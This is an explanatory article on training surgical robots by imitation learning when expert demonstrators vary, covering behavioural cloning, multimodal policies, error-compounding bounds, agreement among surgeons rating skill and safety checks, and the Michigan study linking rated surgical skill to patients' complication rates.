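# Learning from expert demonstrations when experts disagree and vary: evidence from surgery and imitation learning

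## Learning by copying experts, and how experts differ

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by having it copy recorded behaviour. The recordings are called demonstrations, and the person (or sometimes program) who made them is the demonstrator. A demonstration is a long list of situations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took. For a surgical robot, the situation might be a camera image and the position of the instrument tip, and the action might be the tip's next small movement. The learner uses these pairs to build a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces the approach from self-driving cars in the 1980s through helicopter flight to game-playing programs. It also gives the usual reason for choosing imitation learning, which is that good grasping, for example, is simple to show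 a robot but hard to capture in a numerical score.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator would do in a given situation. A loss function measures how wrong the predictions are, and training adjusts the policy to minimise the total loss over all the recordings. For movements, a common loss is squared error, the squared distance between the predicted movement and the recorded one. Log loss is used for choices among separate options. It is the natural logarithm of one over the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. The loss is about 0.1 if the policy gave that action a 90% chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. Both losses measure how well the policy predicts the demonstrator's action, but not whether that action was good.

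Reinforcement learning works without a demonstrator. The learner tries actions, receives a score from a reward function (a numerical measure of how good a situation or action is for the task) and keeps the actions that score well. Somebody has to supply the reward function, and the learner makes mistakes as it trains, so a surgical learner cannot train on patients.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer the reward function that the demonstrators seem to pursue, instead of copying their movements. It then looks for a policy that scores well on that function. Such a policy can in principle score better than the demonstrators did. However, the inferred function can be wrong, because many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

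### Four reasons why demonstrations differ

Two surgeons closing the same wound will move differently, and so will one surgeon on two different days. The causes of this variation matter because a remedy for one cause can be useless or harmful for another.

Random slips are the mildest kind of variation between demonstrations. Suppose a surgeon means to place every stitch 5 mm from the wound edge but places one at 4 mm and the next at 6 mm. These errors have no consistent direction, so they cancel out as more recordings are averaged. Averaging 100 recordings cuts the random error to a tenth of that in a single recording.

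Averaging more demonstrations does not remove errors caused by unequal skill. A trainee who has not learned to turn the wrist might land at 3 mm every time. If the trainee's recordings are pooled with a consultant's, the average will fall somewhere between the two, however many recordings each adds. The learner therefore needs a measure of skill to decide which demonstrations to give more weight and which to drop. Surgeons have rating scales for one another's technique, but machine learning researchers were slow to account for differences in skill. Li, Kash and Hofmann (2018), in *Learning good policies from suboptimal demonstrations*, noted that most results on imitation rested on an unstated assumption that the expert was good, and found that a then-recent method did poorly without a good expert.

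A skill score cannot be used to tell apart two different but equally good techniques, because both deserve full marks. For example, one surgeon might reach a loop of bowel from the left and another from the right. The learner has to treat the two approaches separately, or choose one and use it consistently.

Experts are hardest to copy when their aims differ. Two surgeons may remove the same tumour differently, one cutting a wide margin to lower the chance of leaving cancer behind and the other sparing tissue to preserve function. Both may carry out their plan perfectly, so neither more data nor a rating of technique will settle which of them the machine should copy. Somebody has to choose the aim, or label each demonstration with its aim so that the policy can take it as an input. Inverse reinforcement learning can help recover the aims, but only if it is fitted to each surgeon's recordings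 separately. If the recordings are pooled, it may return a compromise that none of the surgeons holds.

A recording does not show why a surgeon moved in a particular way. A needle that goes in 2 mm off the usual line could reflect any of the four causes, or something the recording missed, such as stiff tissue that the surgeon felt but the camera could not show. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to catch and tension the thread while a surgeon sutures. They avoided disagreement between operators by having one operator give all 160 demonstrations, "to keep motion style consistent". But the robot then copies that person's habits, and the data give it no way to separate the good ones from the bad. Their policies caught the thread in 50 to 75% of controlled trials, and the team lists data from several operators as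 a next step.

### Steering between two good answers

Suppose a vessel lies straight ahead of the instrument. Half the demonstrators pass 10 mm to its left and half pass 10 mm to its right, and all of them are safe. Let x be the sideways position that the policy predicts, with the vessel at 0. The average squared error is

½(x + 10)² + ½(x − 10)² = x² + 100.

This loss is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 100, so the best policy by this measure steers into the vessel. A policy that copied the right-hand group perfectly would have a loss of 200, because it would be 20 mm away from everyone in the other group. More demonstrations in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 0 more precise. With an uneven split, the policy still takes a path that nobody demonstrated. If 70% of demonstrators go left, for example, it passes 4 mm to the left of the vessel.

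Using absolute error, the plain distance, only partly solves the problem. With an even split, every path between the two groups has the same average error of 10 mm, including the path through the vessel. With an uneven split, the path with the lowest average error is the median, which lies with the larger group.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) set up nearly this situation with a surgical robot in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. The robot had to grasp bowel tissue in a model abdomen while avoiding a marked spot that stood for a tumour or other delicate area. Half of the 90 demonstrations showed a grasp to one side of the spot and half to the other. A policy that could produce only one action per situation reached for the forbidden spot in all 20 trials. A policy built on flow matching, which can represent several possible actions, succeeded in 19 of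 20.

Flow matching and its relative, diffusion, avoid the average by generating an action instead of predicting a single best one. The robot controller in *Diffusion Policy* (2023) starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a sequence of movements. It learns to do this by removing noise added to demonstrated movements. In the vessel example, a starting point on the left drifts towards −10 and one on the right towards +10. Datres and colleagues prove that some starting points must still land in the gap, because a smooth map from noise to actions cannot jump between distant options, and that their share shrinks only as the map gets steeper. The flow-matching policy's one failure ended in the forbidden spot.

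Action-chunking transformers (ACT), another widely used design, may not deserve their reputation for handling disagreement. An action chunk is a short sequence of movements predicted in one go. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced ACT, notes that a person can handle the same situation with different trajectories. ACT therefore includes a "style variable", computed during training from the demonstrated movements, which is meant to account for those differences. In use, however, ACT sets the style variable to zero, and so produces one sequence per situation. Because ACT trains on absolute error, each element of that sequence is a median, and Kang (2026) points out in *The Latent That Never Was* that such medians can together form a sequence nobody demonstrated.

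The original evidence for the style variable was that removing its encoder, the part that computes it, cut success on two simulated tasks from 35.3% to 2%. Kang re-ran the comparison and did not find this drop. Across ten pairs of training runs on the original images, success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder, with a confidence interval from −7.0 to +13.6. These results are consistent with a modest benefit from the encoder, but not with a drop as large as the original one when it is removed.

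Representing both options also matters less than the vessel example suggests. One policy that Datres and colleagues tested used only one side and still succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, because that side was safe. Another used both sides almost equally and succeeded in 13 of 20, though with so few trials the difference could be chance. The team also estimated that the standard simulated benchmarks average between 1.0 and about 1.2 distinct options per situation, so diffusion policies' good scores on them are weak evidence that these policies cope with disagreement. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), as Datres and colleagues summarise it, credits the gains from diffusion policies mainly to the step-by-step computation and the noise added in training.

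A policy can also represent several options without distinguishing the good ones from the bad. If three demonstrators in ten pass carelessly close to the vessel, a faithful copy will do so about three times in ten. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), a change to diffusion training restored demonstrated options that ordinary training had under-used, but performance did not improve. Success hardly changed in simulated tasks with two options, and on two real-robot tasks it fell from 75% to 60% and from 100% to 90%. The options were which hand to use, so these drops may reflect what is difficult for the robot more than bad demonstrations.

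### How small errors grow over a long task

Behavioural cloning fits each moment separately, but in an operation each action affects the next situation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on how much this can harm performance. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets. The policy's total penalty then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 out of a possible 100. If each mistake added a penalty of 1 and had no further consequences, the extra penalty would be Tε, or 0.1.

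The hundredfold difference comes from situations that nobody demonstrated. A mistake at any of the 100 steps may put the learner in a situation absent from the recordings, where it can keep failing until the end. This worst case does occur on some tasks. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy, the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the learner is retrained on all the data collected so far. The bound then becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In surgery, u is small for a dropped thread but may be large for a cut artery.

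Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that plain behavioural cloning is better than this history suggests, provided it trains on log loss. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they bound the shortfall in reward by

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R the largest total reward the task can give, |Π| the number of candidate policies and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear, except through R when every step earns reward, and then the growth is linear instead of quadratic. The proof looks at whole runs and asks whether a run contains any departure from the demonstrator at all. The older bound still holds for a policy about which one knows only the error rate per step. The new one needs the candidates to include the demonstrator's own policy, and it stays free of T only if the number of candidates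 does not balloon with the length of the task, as it does when every step has its own separate rule.

This guarantee also requires a consistent demonstrator, and a data set pooled from many unnamed surgeons is, for the learner, roughly equivalent to one surgeon who varies. When the demonstrator varies, the guaranteed limit on the learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with T². The harm from this variation depends on a variance term that measures how much the consequences of the demonstrator's alternative actions differ. Passing left or right of the vessel with equal results adds nothing to this term, but slips and poor technique increase it.

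Learning what a demonstrator would do without slips is much harder than matching the demonstrator's behaviour, slips included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, prove that learning the slip-free behaviour from recordings alone can require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If a surgeon slips at random on 5% of steps, only about 6 in 1,000 recordings of a 100-step task contain no slips. Collecting more demonstrations so that the errors cancel is therefore sound advice for learning the position of a stitch, but it can fail for a whole procedure. Asking the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached, as DAgger does, reduces this growth from exponential to polynomial.

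Robots raise a further difficulty because they move continuously instead of choosing from a list of actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs tasks in which a small error grows by a sixteenth at every step, or by a factor of about 400 over 100 steps, unless it reaches a ceiling first. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes this to mean that no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out exponential growth, and that the log-loss result suits discrete choices better than continuous control. These are worst cases, though, and when Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, they found no loss of performance as the task got longer.

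*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) offers a possible reconciliation: errors compound mainly because the learner cannot represent what the expert does, and less because it has too few examples. That would be a problem for surgical robots, whose demonstrators may act on what they feel as well as what they see. Action chunking, which means predicting several actions at once, helps somewhat whatever the cause. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that it lowers the worst-case rate at which errors grow, if the policy can fit the demonstrator over the whole chunk.

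Nearly all of these guarantees compare the learner with its demonstrator, and Foster and colleagues say they do not assume the demonstrator is any good, so a perfect copy of a poor surgeon has a shortfall of zero. Three questions remain that only actual cases can answer. How does disagreement among demonstrators affect a learner in practice, outside the worst case? If the way to handle unequal skill is to favour the better demonstrators, would agreement among judges be enough to validate the score that identifies them, or would it take better results for the patients of high-scoring surgeons? And can a learner reliably exceed the experts it copied when its training loss does not reward doing so?

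## How far surgeons agree when they rate the same operation

To favour the better demonstrators, a learner needs a score that identifies them. The best-known score of this kind in surgery is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), which a group in Toronto developed in the 1990s. Until then, trainers had relied mostly on their own impressions. Moorthy, Munz and colleagues (2003), in *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery*, criticised the older methods because written examinations tested knowledge rather than technical skill, logbooks recorded which operations a trainee had done but not how well, and even senior surgeons disagreed widely when they rated a trainee without set criteria.

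### The Toronto examination

OSATS is a circuit of practical tests. At each station the trainee has a fixed time to perform a surgical task on a bench model or a live animal, while a surgeon watches and fills in two forms. One is a checklist of steps for that task. The other is a global rating scale, which is the same at every station and has seven items: respect for tissue, time and motion, instrument handling, knowledge of instruments, use of assistants, flow of the operation and forward planning, and knowledge of the specific procedure. The surgeon marks each item from 1 to 5, and written descriptions define 1, 3 and 5. For instrument handling, a 1 means repeated tentative or awkward moves, a 3 means competent use with occasional stiffness, and a 5 means fluid moves with no awkwardness.

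Martin, Regehr and colleagues (1997), in *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents*, tested 20 residents (doctors in specialist training) on both a bench version and a live-animal version. Average inter-rater reliability (how closely different judges agree, with 1 being perfect) was between 0.64 and 0.72. The global ratings, but not the checklists, separated residents by level of training. After a correction for noise in both sets of scores, the correlation between bench and live results was about 0.7. The team called the two formats equivalent, which seems generous, because a correlation of 0.7 means the two sets of scores share only about half of their variation.

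*Testing technical skill via an innovative "bench station" examination* (Reznick, Regehr and colleagues, 1997) reports a larger trial that followed in the same year, in which 48 surgeons judged 48 residents at eight stations over two hours. This time both the checklists and the global scale separated residents by level of training, so the checklists' earlier failure to do so may have been due to the small number of residents. Reliability, meaning how consistently residents kept their order from one station to the next, was 0.78 for the checklists and 0.85 for the global scale. Only one surgeon scored each resident at each station, so these figures don't directly measure how closely two surgeons would agree on the same performance.

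### What inter-rater reliability measures

Suppose two judges watch ten videos and mark each one pass or fail. Both pass the same seven videos and both fail one. Each also passes one video that the other fails. They agree on eight videos out of ten, which sounds good. But each judge passed 80% of the videos, and two judges who handed out passes at that rate without watching would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for two passes, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for two fails). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

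kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

So the judges achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each had passed five videos instead of eight, chance agreement would have been 50%, and still agreeing on eight videos would have given a kappa of 0.6.

For numerical scores, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the performances rather than from differences between judges or random error, so it depends on who is in the sample. If the variance between surgeons is 1 and the variance from judging is 0.5, the ICC is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the surgeons were closer in skill, with a variance of 0.25, the same judging errors would give an ICC of 0.33. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation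 of educational assessments*, warn that reliability is typically lower in more homogeneous groups. An ICC from trainees at several levels may therefore overstate a scale's reliability for consultants.

Adding judges helps. If one judge's score has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

With r = 0.5, the reliability of the average score is 0.75 for three judges and 0.91 for ten. The formula assumes that judges' errors are independent. A judge's score is better modeled as the surgeon's skill, plus a bias that all the judges share, plus that judge's own error. Averaging reduces only the judges' own errors. If every judge marks left-handed surgeons down by half a point because their movements look odd, the average of fifty judges' scores will still be half a point too low. The reliability figure can't be used to detect this bias, because the formula counts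 anything the judges have in common as skill.

Reviewers also differ in strictness. In *Implementation and validation of a competency assessment tool for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, one video reviewer gave an average OSATS score of 4.26 and another gave 3.75. A difference of this size can determine who counts as an expert demonstrator if the reviewers rate different surgeons, though it doesn't affect the ranking if both rate everyone. The same reviewers did not differ significantly on a scale written specifically for gallbladder removal, which suggests that more concrete criteria can narrow such gaps.

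Training judges also brings their ratings closer together. In *Novel Assessments of Technical and Nontechnical Cardiac Surgery Quality*, Likosky, Yule and colleagues (2021) planned to admit only assessors who reached 70% agreement with the investigators' own ratings. This requirement sensibly excludes careless assessors, but it also excludes careful ones who hold a different view of good technique, so part of the agreement among those who remain comes from the selection.

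### What a score is valid for

Even a very reliable score can be a poor guide to action. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Many doctors no longer recommend it for screening, because PSA is often raised in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies, and because treating the cancers it finds often does not help. The test remains useful for monitoring men already treated for prostate cancer. Validity, in the modern sense, therefore applies to a particular use of a score rather than to the test itself.

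Samuel Messick's framework, which the field adopted as a standard in 1999, lists five sources of evidence for validity. Agreement between judges is part of one of them, internal structure, which includes reliability. Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the skill being rated. Response process evidence concerns whether the recorded marks reflect what the judges saw, which they may not if the video or training is poor. The other two sources are the score's relationships with other measures and the consequences of using it.

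Michael Kane's framework arranges the same concerns as a chain of four inferences, and Cook and Hatala recommend testing the shakiest link first. The chain looks like this if someone wants to use OSATS scores to choose demonstrators for a surgical robot:

1. *Scoring:* the marks capture how well the surgeon performed at a station.
2. *Generalisation:* the total over a few stations, from a few judges, reflects performance across the whole range of such tasks.
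3. *Extrapolation:* performance in the examination reflects performance on patients.
4. *Decision:* a robot trained on the high scorers would operate better than one trained on everybody.

Inter-rater reliability bears mainly on the second inference. The fourth matters most here, but the Toronto studies examined residents and so did not need to test it. The American College of Surgeons (2023) gives an example of a claim closer to what such tests can support: a surgeon who reaches the pass mark on a simulated repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm may start supervised training on patients. Evidence for that decision would not justify ranking surgeons who have done the repair for years.

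### Why telling novices from experts proves little

Researchers most often support a skill score by showing that it rises with experience. In *Using the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) global rating scale*, Niitsu, Hirabayashi and colleagues (2012) compared ten trainees' scores with their years since qualifying. Both Toronto studies relied on a similar comparison between levels of training.

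Experience defines the groups, but the score is supposed to measure skill. Senior surgeons are also older, more confident and more familiar with the equipment, and a measure of any of these would separate the groups too. Passing the test therefore rules out very little, but the test is still worth running because a score that did not separate first-year trainees from consultants would be hard to defend as a measure of skill.

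The evidence for rating scales such as OSATS is weakest for choosing among experienced surgeons, which is what imitation learning needs. Suppose consultants average 4.0 on a scale and trainees average 2.5, and scores within each group differ only because of judging error, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score then ranks a randomly chosen consultant above a randomly chosen trainee about 98% of the time, but it picks the better of two consultants only half the time, which is no better than chance. In a sample made up equally of both groups, two judges' scores would still correlate at about 0.69, which is within the range that Martin and colleagues reported. Their residents were probably more alike than this, so the example doesn't estimate how well OSATS works. But it does show that a scale can have respectable reliability and clearly separate novices from experts while giving no information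 about which expert is better.

Comparing residents at the same level of training is a fairer test. In *Validation of an objective structured assessment of technical skill for surgical residents*, Faulkner, Regehr and colleagues (1996) ranked six senior and six junior residents separately by their OSATS marks and compared these rankings with those made by faculty surgeons. The two sets of rankings generally matched well for the seniors and poorly for the juniors. With only six people in each group, one or two swapped places change the correlation a good deal. The faculty rankings are also human judgments and may share the OSATS judges' biases.

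Following people over time gives stronger evidence. In *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency*, de Montbrun, Louridas and Grantcharov used the results of 133 first-year residents in Toronto between 2002 and 2012, and concluded that passing OSATS can predict later performance. These were trainees, however. For established surgeons, the most relevant comparison is between their ratings and their patients' complications, which the Michigan studies made.

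### A safety judgement that divides experts

Experts might agree more when they rate a specific safety check with written criteria than when they rate general technique, which is vague. Gallbladder surgery has such a check. To remove the gallbladder by keyhole surgery, the surgeon must clip and cut the cystic duct, which drains it. The common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, can look very similar, and cutting it by mistake seriously harms the patient. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2024), in *Endoscapes2023*, attribute 97% of major bile duct injuries to this kind of misperception.

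Surgeons are therefore supposed to obtain the "critical view of safety" before they cut anything. It has three criteria. The surgeon must see exactly two tubes entering the gallbladder. The surgeon must have cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct. The surgeon must also have separated the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver bed, or cystic plate.

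Mascagni and colleagues had three trained surgeons judge 11,090 still frames from 201 operations. The average kappa between pairs of surgeons was 0.38 for the full critical view. For the separate criteria, it was 0.53 for the cleared triangle, 0.44 for the cystic plate and 0.33 for the two tubes, the criterion most closely related to the mistake the check is meant to prevent. A kappa this low can still mean that the surgeons agreed on most frames. Only 6% of frames showed the full view by majority vote, and if each surgeon passed about that many, a kappa of 0.38 corresponds to raw agreement of around 93%. Nearly all of that agreement would be on frames where the view was plainly absent, and the difficulty lies in the few frames where at least one surgeon thought it was present.

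Some of the disagreement over single frames could come from timing, with one surgeon accepting the view ten seconds before another. Timing explains a lot of the disagreement when surgical videos are labelled by phase of the operation, a more descriptive task. In *OmniRAS* (2026), kappa for eleven phases was 0.66 when annotators had to agree at the exact moment, and 0.81 with a tolerance of four seconds either side. The team checked that the increase did not come simply from dropping frames from the comparison.

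Experts still disagree when they rate whole videos, which removes most of the timing problem. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection, from a competition run by the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). It contains 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, each showing the 90 seconds before the first clip. Three of 20 expert judges rated each video, and *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) reports their votes. No judge saw the full critical view in 559 videos, one did in 192, two did in 121 and all three did in 128, so the panel split on 313 videos, almost a third. These counts imply that two judges of the same video agreed 79% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.47. That is higher than the kappa for single frames, but these judges had all studied the same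 consensus protocol and passed a competency examination.

Studies that score the view on a scale give only weak evidence of better agreement. A common scale gives each criterion 0 to 2 points and treats a total of 5 or 6 as satisfactory. In *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety*, a surgeon and a resident each scored 283 videos, and the ICC was 0.632 overall and 0.508 for clearing the triangle. Those values describe the reliability of the two raters' average score. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single rater would be about 0.46 overall and 0.34 for the triangle. *Automated analysis of intraoperative phase in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports an ICC of 0.675 between two raters, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.077 to 0.85, or from near-random scoring to excellent agreement.

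Some surgeons may not know the definition of the critical view of safety. In a Sichuan survey reported in *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, 85 of 105 surgeons understood the basic idea, but only 5 could give all three criteria without a mistake. Surgeons who misunderstood the second or third criterion were much less likely to achieve the view in their own operations. A panel of surgeons who had all learned the same wrong definition would agree closely, but their labels would reflect that definition rather than the correct one.

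### Crowds that match surgeons

Expert judges are expensive and slow, so researchers have asked whether members of the public, recruited online and paid small sums, could rate surgical videos instead. The results are mixed. *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill* (Wan, Peven and colleagues, 2024) summarises early studies that found high correlations and small differences between crowd and expert ratings, and a later study that found a poor correlation and concluded that experts have to do the rating.

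Crowd workers do well when the answer is visible on the screen. *COMPASS* (2022) had them label the state of simple bench tasks moment by moment, such as what an instrument was holding or touching. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.84 among the workers and 0.92 between their majority labels and surgeons' labels. This is good evidence that lay people can produce this kind of label, but little evidence about whether they can judge skill.

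A crowd's skill scores can correlate perfectly with expert surgeons' scores and still lead to different pass decisions. For example, a crowd that scored everyone one point higher than the experts did would pass some people the experts would fail. If the videos range from beginners to consultants, the crowd may also be matching the experts by noticing obvious hesitation, which would not help it rank consultants against each other.

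If the crowd passes both tests, its scores are a cheap substitute for the experts' scores, but they include the same biases, and any doubts about the validity of the experts' scores apply equally to them. A close match may even be a reason for some suspicion, because somebody who has never studied anatomy can see whether a hand is steady and quick, but usually not whether it is cutting in the right place. If such a person can reproduce a surgeon's score, the score may depend mostly on steadiness and speed. Steadiness and speed could still be what matters for patients, but agreement with the crowd cannot show whether they are.

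### What a majority label hides

Datasets for machine learning usually combine several experts' votes into one label by majority. This works well if the dissenting vote was a slip, because the other experts are unlikely to make the same one. It works less well if the dissenter applies a different standard, and it gives the wrong answer if the dissenter noticed something the others missed. The learner receives the same label in all three cases.

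When a panel is small, the label depends partly on which experts happen to be on it. If 12 of the 20 SAGES experts would pass a video and 8 would fail it, three experts drawn at random would still fail it by majority about 34% of the time. For videos that failed with one judge dissenting, Xiang and colleagues estimated the share that most of the expert pool would also fail. The estimate was 77% under their fitted statistical model, but without the model's assumptions, the votes are compatible with anything from 38% to 100%.

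The rule for combining judges' votes also affects whether a video passes. The SAGES labels are based on the majority vote on each criterion separately. If one judge accepts all three criteria, a second accepts only the first two and a third accepts only the first and last, every criterion has a majority, so the video passes although two of the three judges failed it. Eighteen of the 1,000 videos passed with only one judge accepting all three criteria.

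A learner can also be more likely to pass an inadequate video by mistake when the judges disagreed about it. Xiang and colleagues trained a program to confirm the critical view and set its threshold so that it would wrongly confirm about 10% of inadequate videos. In a test on 300 videos, it wrongly confirmed 17 of the 199 that no judge had passed (9%) and 8 of the 39 that one judge had passed (21%). A stricter threshold, set to reduce errors on the disputed videos, lowered wrong confirmations among them to 2 of 39, but the program then confirmed only 10% of the adequate videos in time, down from 35%. Neither the overall error rate nor a dataset with only majority labels would have revealed this problem, because identifying the disputed videos requires the individual votes.

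Xiang and colleagues trained on the proportion of judges who said yes, which preserves the split but not the reason for it. Repeat ratings can help reveal the reason, because a judge who slipped will usually give a different answer the second time, while a judge with a different standard will give the same one. In *Heidelberg Colorectal Data Set for Surgical Data Science* (2020), a surgeon who relabelled the phases of operations matched the original labels with a kappa of 0.83, while four other surgeons matched them with kappas between 0.68 and 0.79. At least for phases, then, a good part of the apparent disagreement between people came from inconsistency within one person. Safety judgements have been checked less in this way. In *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy critical view of safety (LC-CVS)* (2023), Adrales, Ardito and colleagues gave 12 experts 35 different videos and only one duplicate.

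Knowing who cast each vote also helps. Surgeons disagreed on 20 of the Endoscapes2023 videos that Xiang and colleagues used for development, and the same lenient surgeon dissented in 18 of them. This looks like a consistent difference in standards, which a learner could model by treating that surgeon's votes separately. The SAGES collection is several times larger, but its organisers have not released the judges' identities, so outside researchers cannot do the same for its 313 split votes.

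## The Michigan studies: do skill ratings predict patients' outcomes?

Judges who agree closely about a surgeon's skill could all be responding to something that makes no difference to patients. To find out, researchers must compare ratings of a group of surgeons with their patients' outcomes. A skill measure that has been compared in this way is called an outcome-linked metric. The best-known example comes from Michigan, where bariatric (weight-loss) surgeons already pooled their results in a statewide registry that outsiders audit.

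### Twenty videos and 10,343 patients

Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 of these surgeons to each choose one video of a laparoscopic gastric bypass that represented their usual work. In this keyhole operation, the surgeon seals off the top of the stomach to form a small pouch and connects the pouch directly to the small intestine. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose operation they were watching, scored each video from 1 to 5 on an adapted version of OSATS. Average scores ran from 2.6 to 4.8, a wide spread for fully trained surgeons.

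The team then compared the scores with the outcomes of 10,343 patients in the registry. The table compares the five lowest-scoring surgeons with the five highest-scoring. The rows on surgical-site problems, lung problems and yearly caseload come from the Los Angeles Times' *In weight-loss surgery, skill matters. A lot* (2013).

| | Bottom quartile | Top quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% |
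| Surgical-site complications | 4.6% | 1.04% |
| Lung complications | 3.91% | 0.71% |
| Reoperation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Operating time | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |
| Bypasses per surgeon per year | 53 | 157 |

The gap in complications is 9.3 percentage points, or one extra patient with a complication for about every 11 operations. The comparison also addresses the main weakness of the earlier evidence for rating scales, because it included only established surgeons. Seniority does not explain the scores, since the top surgeons did not necessarily have the longest careers, extra fellowship training or a post at a teaching hospital.

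The difference in death rates is based on very few deaths. If the surgeons kept up those yearly caseloads for the six years of registry data, the bottom five operated on about 1,600 patients, of whom roughly four died, and the top five operated on about 4,700, of whom roughly two died.

### Why complication rates alone cannot rank surgeons

Comparing complication rates directly, instead of rating videos, is an unreliable way for a hospital to find its best surgeon, because chance can make the same surgeon's rate low one year and high the next. If a surgeon's true complication rate is p, the rate observed in n patients has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true rate of 8% and 100 patients, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so the observed rate will fall between about 2.7% and 13.3% in 95% of such samples.

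Ranking surgeons by their results makes the problem worse. If 20 surgeons all have a true rate of 8% and each treats 100 patients, the five with the best results will show a rate of about 5% on average, and the five with the worst about 11%. Adding patients shrinks these chance differences slowly. To have an 80% chance of telling a surgeon with a true rate of 8% from one with a true rate of 10%, a hospital would need about 3,200 patients for each. A surgeon in Michigan's top group would take 20 years to perform that many bypasses, and one in the bottom group would take 60.

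The Michigan comparison avoids this problem because the judges sorted the surgeons without seeing their results. Bad luck was therefore no more likely to affect one group than the other, and pooling five surgeons' patients averages much of it out. The main practical advantage of a skill rating is that, if it works, one video can provide information that would take years to collect from complications.

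However, pooling patients does not increase the number of surgeons, and each quartile contains only five. One surgeon with a complication rate of 30% and four with rates just under 11% would average 14.5% if they had equal numbers of patients. There are 252 ways to split ten surgeons into two groups of five, so all five low scorers would have worse results than all five high scorers by luck about 0.4% of the time. Even that split would be good evidence but weaker than the study's p-value for complications (below 0.001) suggests, so the p-value must depend on more than the order of those ten surgeons.

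### Skill, caseload and hospital

Some surgeons operate on sicker patients, so the Michigan team used risk-adjusted rates. A statistical model uses recorded facts, such as age and other illnesses, to estimate each patient's chance of a complication. Adding up these chances for a surgeon's patients gives the number of complications expected if an average surgeon had treated them. Suppose the overall rate is 8%. Surgeon A has 12 complications in 100 patients, and the expected number is 12. Surgeon B has 8 in 100, and the expected number is 5. The ratio of observed to expected complications is 1.0 for A and 1.6 for B. Multiplying by 8% gives adjusted rates of 8% for A and 12.8% for B, so B has the higher adjusted rate even though A has the higher raw rate.

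The adjustment accounts only for what the registry records. If scar tissue from an earlier operation makes a bypass harder and nobody enters it in the database, the model will treat that patient as an easy case. Adjusting for patients also doesn't account for differences between surgeons' workplaces.

Caseload is the most obvious of these differences, since the top group performed three times as many bypasses a year as the bottom group. Practice may have made those surgeons better, in which case the ratings reflect a real effect of practice on technique. But a busy surgeon also tends to have a practised team and nurses who recognise an early leak. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety*, a 2026 analysis of the UK's national registry, found fewer obstructions and fewer serious complications at busier hospitals but could not establish whether expertise, technique or care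 around the operation was responsible. Correcting for caseload would be right if the team explains the result, but if practice works through skill, it would remove part of the effect under study. Twenty surgeons are too few to separate these explanations.

The lung complications add to the suspicion that surgeons' technical skill explains only part of the difference in outcomes. They were more than five times as common in the bottom group, while reoperations, which should depend more directly on how well the surgeon stitched, were about twice as common. Slower surgery could explain the extra lung complications, since the patient spends longer under anaesthetic, but so could poorer care on the ward.

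A patient choosing a surgeon gets the hospital too, so which explanation is right matters much less to them than to someone choosing whom a robot should copy. The robot would learn the surgeon's movements but would not have the same ward nurses, practised team or judgement about which patients to operate on. If those other factors produced half of the gap in outcomes, copying the top-rated surgeon's movements could close at most the other half.

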